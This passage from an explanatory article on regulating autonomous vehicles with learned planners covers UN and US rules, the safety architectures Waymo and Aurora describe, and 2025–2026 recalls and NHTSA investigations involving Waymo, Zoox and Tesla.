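The rules have no separate requirements for end-to-end networks, in which one model does everything from perception to planning. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether such systems need them. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, Japan's paper lists three difficulties: little insight into decisions, behaviour that is hard to reproduce and accidents whose cause investigators can't find. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver its amendments.

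### The federal position in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard sets how well an automated system must drive. Existing standards cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes many of these standards as written around the technology of the 1970s or 1980s.

The United States voted for the global regulation in June, but the vote does not oblige it to adopt the text. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, a country is expected to start its national adoption process but can give written notice that it cannot incorporate the rules. NHTSA is also rewriting its voluntary guidance, with planned chapters including safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. The comment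 period runs until 31 July 2027.

NHTSA's main powers apply after deployment, when it can demand data, investigate suspected defects and require recalls. Since 2021, a standing order has also required companies to report certain crashes. A company therefore needs no federal approval of a learned planner's driving before carrying passengers, though states may require permits.

### What Waymo and Aurora say about their own systems

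Waymo runs robotaxis and Aurora runs driverless lorries, and both use neural networks for perception and planning. What follows are the companies' own claims.

The *Waymo Safety Report* (2021) describes a second computer that runs constantly and brings the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. Braking, steering and power also have backups. A separate collision-avoidance system monitors the road ahead and behind, and brakes if the main system does not respond to an obstacle. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that an onboard validation layer checks the trajectories that Waymo's learned model produces.

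Aurora organises its published safety case framework around five claims: that the vehicle is proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, continuously improving, resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and made by a trustworthy organisation. The first claim roughly matches the scope of ISO 21448, and the second that of ISO 26262. A fault management system monitors the lorry's hardware and software and can make it pull over. Aurora calls its planning method "verifiable AI". Networks propose and rank manoeuvres, while fixed rules, such as stopping at red lights, limit the choice.

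Both designs resemble the Simplex architecture and the command filters described earlier. The duplicated computers and brakes protect against malfunctions. Only the independent collision check, the validation layer and the fixed rules can catch a wrong decision by an intact network. Performance figures would be most useful for these parts, but the two companies' general safety documents do not report what share of bad plans the checks catch or how often they interrupt good ones.

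Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles (91 million kilometres) of the company's driverless travel with benchmarks for human drivers and found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The study passed peer review, but it measures the whole service on the roads Waymo chose, so it can't show how much any one safeguard contributed.

### Recalls and investigations in 2025 and 2026

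In an American recall, the manufacturer files the description of the defect, so the right-hand column below gives the companies' accounts rather than findings by NHTSA.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Drive into gates, chains and similar barriers |
| Zoox, early May 2025 | 270 | Mispredict a car approaching from the side |
| Zoox, late May 2025 | 270 | Move off with a fallen road user close beside it |
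| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Pass a school bus that had stopped for children |

All four problems look like functional insufficiencies. None of these filings lists a broken sensor or computer as the cause, and the companies corrected the problems with new software.

In late May, Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, issued a recall over a car's decision to move after a collision, similar to the decision that had led Cruise to recall its fleet a year and a half earlier. A person on an electric scooter had run into a Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fallen beside it. According to Zoox, the car started to move again and then stopped without touching the rider a second time. Zoox's update improved the tracking of people very near the car.

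NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car correctly stop beside a bus, then wrongly drive around the front of it while children were getting off. Austin's school district counted 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district's count is a reason to test a repaired planner independently before relying on it, although it is not a regulator's finding.

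On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time.

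A fast reaction answers only Waymo's question, because a planner can react in time by the usual measure and still have been driving too fast for what it could not see. The car braked from about 27 to under 10 kilometres an hour. With the same braking from the same point, a car approaching at 25 kilometres an hour would have stopped just short of the child.

A real case similar to the sun-blinded camera is NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which relies on cameras. The agency opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, it moved to an engineering analysis, the stage before a possible recall request, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Its stated concern, which is not a final finding, was that the software for detecting degraded camera images failed to detect them or warned the driver only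 just before the crash. Tesla maintains that the driver must supervise at all times. The UN rules published on EUR-Lex also leave responsibility with the driver when a system provides driver assistance, so the new regulation on automated driving would not cover this system.

Remote help can also come too late when many cars need it at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars blocked several junctions. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person, and that a sudden surge in requests created a backlog. Requesting confirmation was reasonable for each car individually, but the outage triggered requests across the fleet, and staff could not answer them all in time.
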